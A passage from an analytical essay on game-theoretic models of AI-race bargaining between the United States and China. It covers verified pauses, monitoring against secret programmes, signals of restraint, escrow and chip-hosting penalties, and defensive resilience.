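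Roussel and colleagues find the same effect in their full model. When the winner gains less over the loser, a pause needs less fear of catastrophe to be stable. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable also helps, because neither state can be sure that racing would bring victory. In their model, a pause is harder to secure when both states prefer one but don't trust each other to keep it, or when the leading state is willing to pause but its rival races to overtake it.

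They also argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing expert statements and polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll measures public opinion, but the model depends on what the American and Chinese governments fear. The model also leaves out the option of attacking. A leading state that wanted to pause while its rival raced ahead might consider a strike, since it would expect to lose its lead.

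### How long a pause can last

Two governments that want a pause still have to worry that one of them will secretly continue. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculated how long a paused leader would have to respond before the follower caught up.

The leader has more time than the size of its lead suggests, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. If u is the ratio of the progress a follower makes by copying to the progress it makes through its own research, and both countries were advancing at the same speed before the halt, then

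catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

When u is 3.9, copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, and catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

This window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding computing power and a secret programme that starts later can move faster. If the follower started one after a year of the pause, it could catch up in 8.6 months. If it started after two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same throughout the pause.

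Gan then asks whether the governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each government gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances without an answer. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0. Suppose inspectors discover secret programmes at an average rate of m a month, and the rival has w months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

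m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w

which is about 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Each government gains 1.5 from cooperating and will spend no more than that, which at the assumed price buys a rate of about 0.056 a month. That is too little once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Terms of the pause | Last month in which both governments would cooperate |
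|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries also verify that they do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, which gives both countries more to lose from cheating. An agreement that also froze computing power would stop the balance of power from shifting, since growth in computing power drives the shift.

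Gan applies this test to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Under the main example's assumptions, cooperation would fail long before the five years ended, though the exact timing depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that passing the paused leader is valuable in itself. In that example, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the leader during the pause, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field.

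Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would fail to catch about two-thirds of secret programmes in time. It would still deter cheating because a government would lose so much if caught. A government that feared conquest might demand a better chance of detection. Cutting the chance of missing a programme to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither government in the example would pay for, even at the start.

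A verified pause is hardest to sustain between near equals. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Yet near equals may also be the least likely to start a preventive war, because states in the bargaining model have little reason to fight if they expect to remain near equals.

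Making it harder for the follower to copy the leader has a similar drawback. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 and give the leader more time to respond to cheating. But the follower would also fall further behind if the pause ended, so it would have more to gain from striking early.

### Hidden models and the fear of disaster

Cheating is more attractive when it takes longer to discover. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this with a model of two AI companies. Each company chooses how fast to improve its AI models. If the best AI model gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

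Suppose each company sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag. A company that breaks an agreement can then race unseen until its first faster-than-agreed model is deployed. By then it has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by its extra speed, and it keeps this lead even if its rival starts racing too.

The effect depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, the companies race even when the lag is very short. If it is high enough, neither gains by racing alone, so they can keep to a safe pace whatever the lag. At risks in between, the agreement holds only if the lag is short enough. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative profit figures, raising a constant risk from 0.6 to 0.9 per period makes the longest lag at which the agreement holds about seven times as long.

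Independent evaluators inside AI companies could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh point to METR, whose staff have already examined internal data at Anthropic. A government could hide a military programme from such evaluators more easily than a company could hide its next product. A government that discovered a hidden lead could also respond with force, which the companies in the model cannot do.

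Fear of disaster can also weaken an agreement, because the threat to resume racing has to be believable. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed this, the leader would rather tolerate a secret advance than respond by racing, so its threat could not deter cheating. After about six months, safety research would make racing safe enough for the threat to work. But cooperation would end at month 10.4 because the time to respond keeps shrinking.

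### What inspectors would have to see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so checking compliance would require access to algorithms, training data and plans for its use. An inspector who saw enough to verify an agreement could also learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses. States accepted inspections of nuclear power plants partly because those inspections revealed little about their conventional forces.

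Gan counts the cost of monitoring only in resources and leaves out what a state loses by revealing secrets. If those losses were as large as the resource cost in the main example, the total would double, and neither government would agree even at the start. Counting chips, which Plan A would require, reveals less about algorithms than inspecting models does, but it would not show what the chips were running. A full list of a country's data centres could also help a rival plan an attack on them.

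Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members could, for example, require AI in weapons to run on separate hardware or to carry a technical marker that civilian systems lack. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets.

They draw a precedent from rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space launchers stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither country did it for arms control.

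Separating military from civilian AI could make agreements about particular weapons easier to verify. It would do less to reassure a laggard that feared an intelligence explosion, because AI systems that automate research could look entirely civilian. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, so their proposal best fits a world where no state expects a large shift in power.

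### Promises of restraint

A leader could keep its advantage and try to convince the laggard that it would not use that advantage for conquest. *Demonstrating Restraint* analyses such assurances as signalling games, in which one side acts to influence what the other believes about its intentions.

In these games, the leader is either aggressive, meaning it gains from dominating the laggard, or restrained, meaning it gains nothing from doing so. Only the leader knows its type. It sends a signal, and the laggard then decides whether to attack. If the laggard does not attack, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

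Suppose that peace is worth 0.50 to each state and an early war 0.40, so each would lose 0.10 by fighting. Domination would give the leader 0.98 and the laggard 0.02. Compared with peace, an aggressive leader would therefore gain 0.48 from domination, and the laggard would lose the same amount.

A leader cannot prove its good intentions here by making a sacrifice it cannot recover (a sunk cost), because an aggressive leader would copy any sacrifice that a restrained leader was willing to make. A restrained leader would give up at most 0.10 to avoid a war, while an aggressive leader would give up as much as 0.58, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. Regular payments that continue whatever the leader does fail for the same reason.

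A leader can also commit itself by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. In the numerical example, the penalty has to be at least 0.48, the full gain from domination. An aggressive leader would accept this arrangement too, so the laggard still would not learn the leader's intentions. But the laggard would no longer need to know them, because even an aggressive leader would do better by keeping its promise.

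A penalty that large would take nearly everything the leader has in peace. In the ordinary shift from the running example, the leader could get 0.72 by fighting and has to settle for 0.60, so a penalty of only 0.12 is enough. Restraint is therefore easiest to guarantee when the leader's advantage is well short of decisive.

Public promises usually bind governments because breaking them damages their reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that this might not be enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and other countries might no longer be able to. Reputation could still matter a little to a country that would rather lead a prosperous world than rule a hostile one.

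### When intentions change

A sincere promise may not last, since a government can lose power or change its mind. If c is the laggard's loss from an early war and V_B is its loss from domination, the laggard attacks when the chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive exceeds c/V_B. The table applies this threshold to attacks from earlier examples, still assuming that the laggard has 0.50 in peace and would keep 0.02 under domination.

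| Laggard's way of attacking | Loss from attacking (c) | Highest chance of changed intentions it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| All-out nuclear war that destroys 90% of the stake | 0.45 | 94% |
| War that destroys 20% | 0.10 | 21% |
| Limited strike with a 5% risk of total escalation | 0.035 | 7% |

The figure for the limited strike assumes that the strike would settle the dispute, which sabotage rarely does. Even so, a promise good enough to prevent a nuclear war may not prevent sabotage. Few governments could convince a rival that their successors were less than 7% likely to abandon the promise.

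American institutions could make such a change less likely, or at least slower. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over the use of force. One earlier bill would have required a president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. The law on covert action also has exceptions that can keep most of Congress uninformed for a long time.

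These measures would slow a government that respected its own laws. But they would be much less reassuring to a rival that thought the prospect of overwhelming power might make American leaders more aggressive.

### Penalties and limits built into the technology

Because ordinary penalties are likely to be too small, *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers more speculative ones. Under an escrow arrangement, the leader would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. But if the third party returned them on a fixed date, the leader could wait until then to attack. A sum that seems large today might also matter little to a country that AI had made far richer.

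Computer chips might avoid both problems. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to capture the chips as it attacked, but it would then have to win two operations at once. In the bargaining model, the arrangement would both penalize an attack and make the shift in power smaller, because a leader that lost much of its computing power as soon as it attacked would be less likely to win.

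The host country would have to be strong or distant enough to act against American wishes, and the chips would have to make up a large part of American computing power. A president would probably not agree to this unless war already seemed close, and by then there might be no time to move the chips.

The leader could also build weapons that work only in defence, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's territory or a system that stays locked until it detects an attack. The leader could still defend itself but could not use these weapons to back its demands, so the laggard would have less reason to fear those demands.

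A limit based on location is simpler than one based on detecting an attack, because the weapon only has to determine its position. A system that must recognise an attack is easier to deceive. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. Both kinds of limit would reassure a rival only if defensive weapons made up most of the leader's arsenal and the rival could check that there were no unrestricted ones. Nuclear powers already use electronic locks to stop anyone from firing a weapon without authorisation, but those locks don't prevent the government from ordering an attack.

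The United States could also train its AI systems to refuse to help subjugate other countries. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. If every capable system reliably refused, the leader would be much less able to dominate others, whatever its government wanted.

Developers cannot yet train AI systems to refuse harmful requests reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can often remove this training cheaply. The laggard would need evidence that every known system had kept the training and that no secret system lacked it. A model that refused to plan a conquest might still do scientific research that led to new weapons, or help to build a successor that did not refuse. To prevent it from helping to build such a successor, developers would have to make the refusal permanent across generations of AI. That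 would itself be dangerous, because people might then be unable to correct a mistake in a system's goals.

A model's refusals are better suited to slowing a government down than to guaranteeing restraint. If officials had to retrain the model before using it against another country, more people would know about the plan and have time to object.

### Why doubt and a short lead make restraint easier

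The promises considered so far had to satisfy a laggard that was sure the leader would gain a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that real governments are less certain. They may doubt that AI can give any state such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, and that the United States would want to use it for conquest.

If the laggard sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the leader would then get it, there is a 25% chance that the leader's promise not to use it will be tested. If the laggard would lose 0.10 by going to war, it will hold back as long as it thinks the leader is less than 83% likely to use the advantage against it. If it were sure the leader would get the advantage, it would hold back only if it put that likelihood at 21% or less. A laggard that doubts the advantage will arrive could therefore accept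 a weaker promise than one that is certain it will.

Some signals of restraint could reduce the laggard's helpful doubt that the leader will get a decisive advantage. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might suggest that the United States expects to have them soon. If the laggard then put the chance of a decisive advantage at 50% instead of 25%, the highest chance of misuse it would accept would fall from 83% to 42%. Rules that apply to all uses of force would reveal less about AI than rules written for a particular new weapon.

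A promise of restraint is also easier to keep when the lead is temporary, because the promise has to last only until the laggard catches up. Suppose a restrained leader has a 5% chance each year of turning aggressive. Over three years the risk is about 14%, which is below the 21% limit the laggard would accept if its loss from fighting were 0.10. Over twenty years the risk is 64%. On these figures, the laggard could accept a decisive lead of up to about four and a half years without attacking.

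Escrow also works better for a short period. The leader could agree to wait some years after reaching a specified level of AI before recovering its assets, which would give the laggard time to catch up or negotiate a longer settlement. If the lead lasted longer than expected, the two governments would have to extend the arrangement just when the leader had the least need to agree.

A short lead does not help a bargain hold if being ahead is likely to change the leader's intentions, or if the leader expects to lose so much when the lead ends that it would rather fight and accept the penalty. In the second case, the penalty has to outweigh everything the leader could permanently secure while ahead, which may be at least as much as it would gain from a permanent lead.

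### Resilience instead of trust

A state can also prepare to survive its rival's advantage instead of relying on a promise of restraint, so neither state has to believe the other. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose such a strategy, called "rideout," for the United States.

If the laggard adopted the same strategy, it could shrink the shift in power directly by spreading out its forces, strengthening its cyber defences and protecting its nuclear deterrent. In the running example, these measures would have to keep the leader's chance of winning from rising above 0.75. They would take time, so they would work best if the laggard began well before the leader's AI started to improve rapidly.

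Suppose the leader instead made its data centres and armed forces more resilient, reducing the laggard's chance of winning an early war from 0.5 to 0.35. Fighting would then be worth only 0.28 to the laggard, no more than it could keep by waiting, so it would have no reason to attack. But the laggard would also be worse off, because it could no longer threaten an early war to get better terms. If it expected these defences, it might attack before they were ready.

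Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a related conflict between protecting a leader's AI industry and reassuring its rival. A leader could leave its industry open to attack so that the rival could punish it for abusing its power. But this would also make a preventive strike easier, so the leader cannot maximise both protection and reassurance. Mueller still finds many defensive measures attractive because they add little to a state's ability to attack. They can be expensive, and AI companies may resist them if they do not see the need.

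Resilience can help even if it closes only part of the gap. Suppose the laggard's preparations limit the leader's chance of winning to 0.83 instead of 0.9, which raises the share the laggard can keep from 0.28 to about 0.34. If AI also enlarges the stake by 10%, and an early war would forfeit that growth, the laggard can expect about 0.37. The leader would then need to guarantee only another 0.03, a quarter of the original shortfall, to make waiting as good as fighting. Ordinary diplomacy could achieve a penalty of that size, but not one of 0.48.
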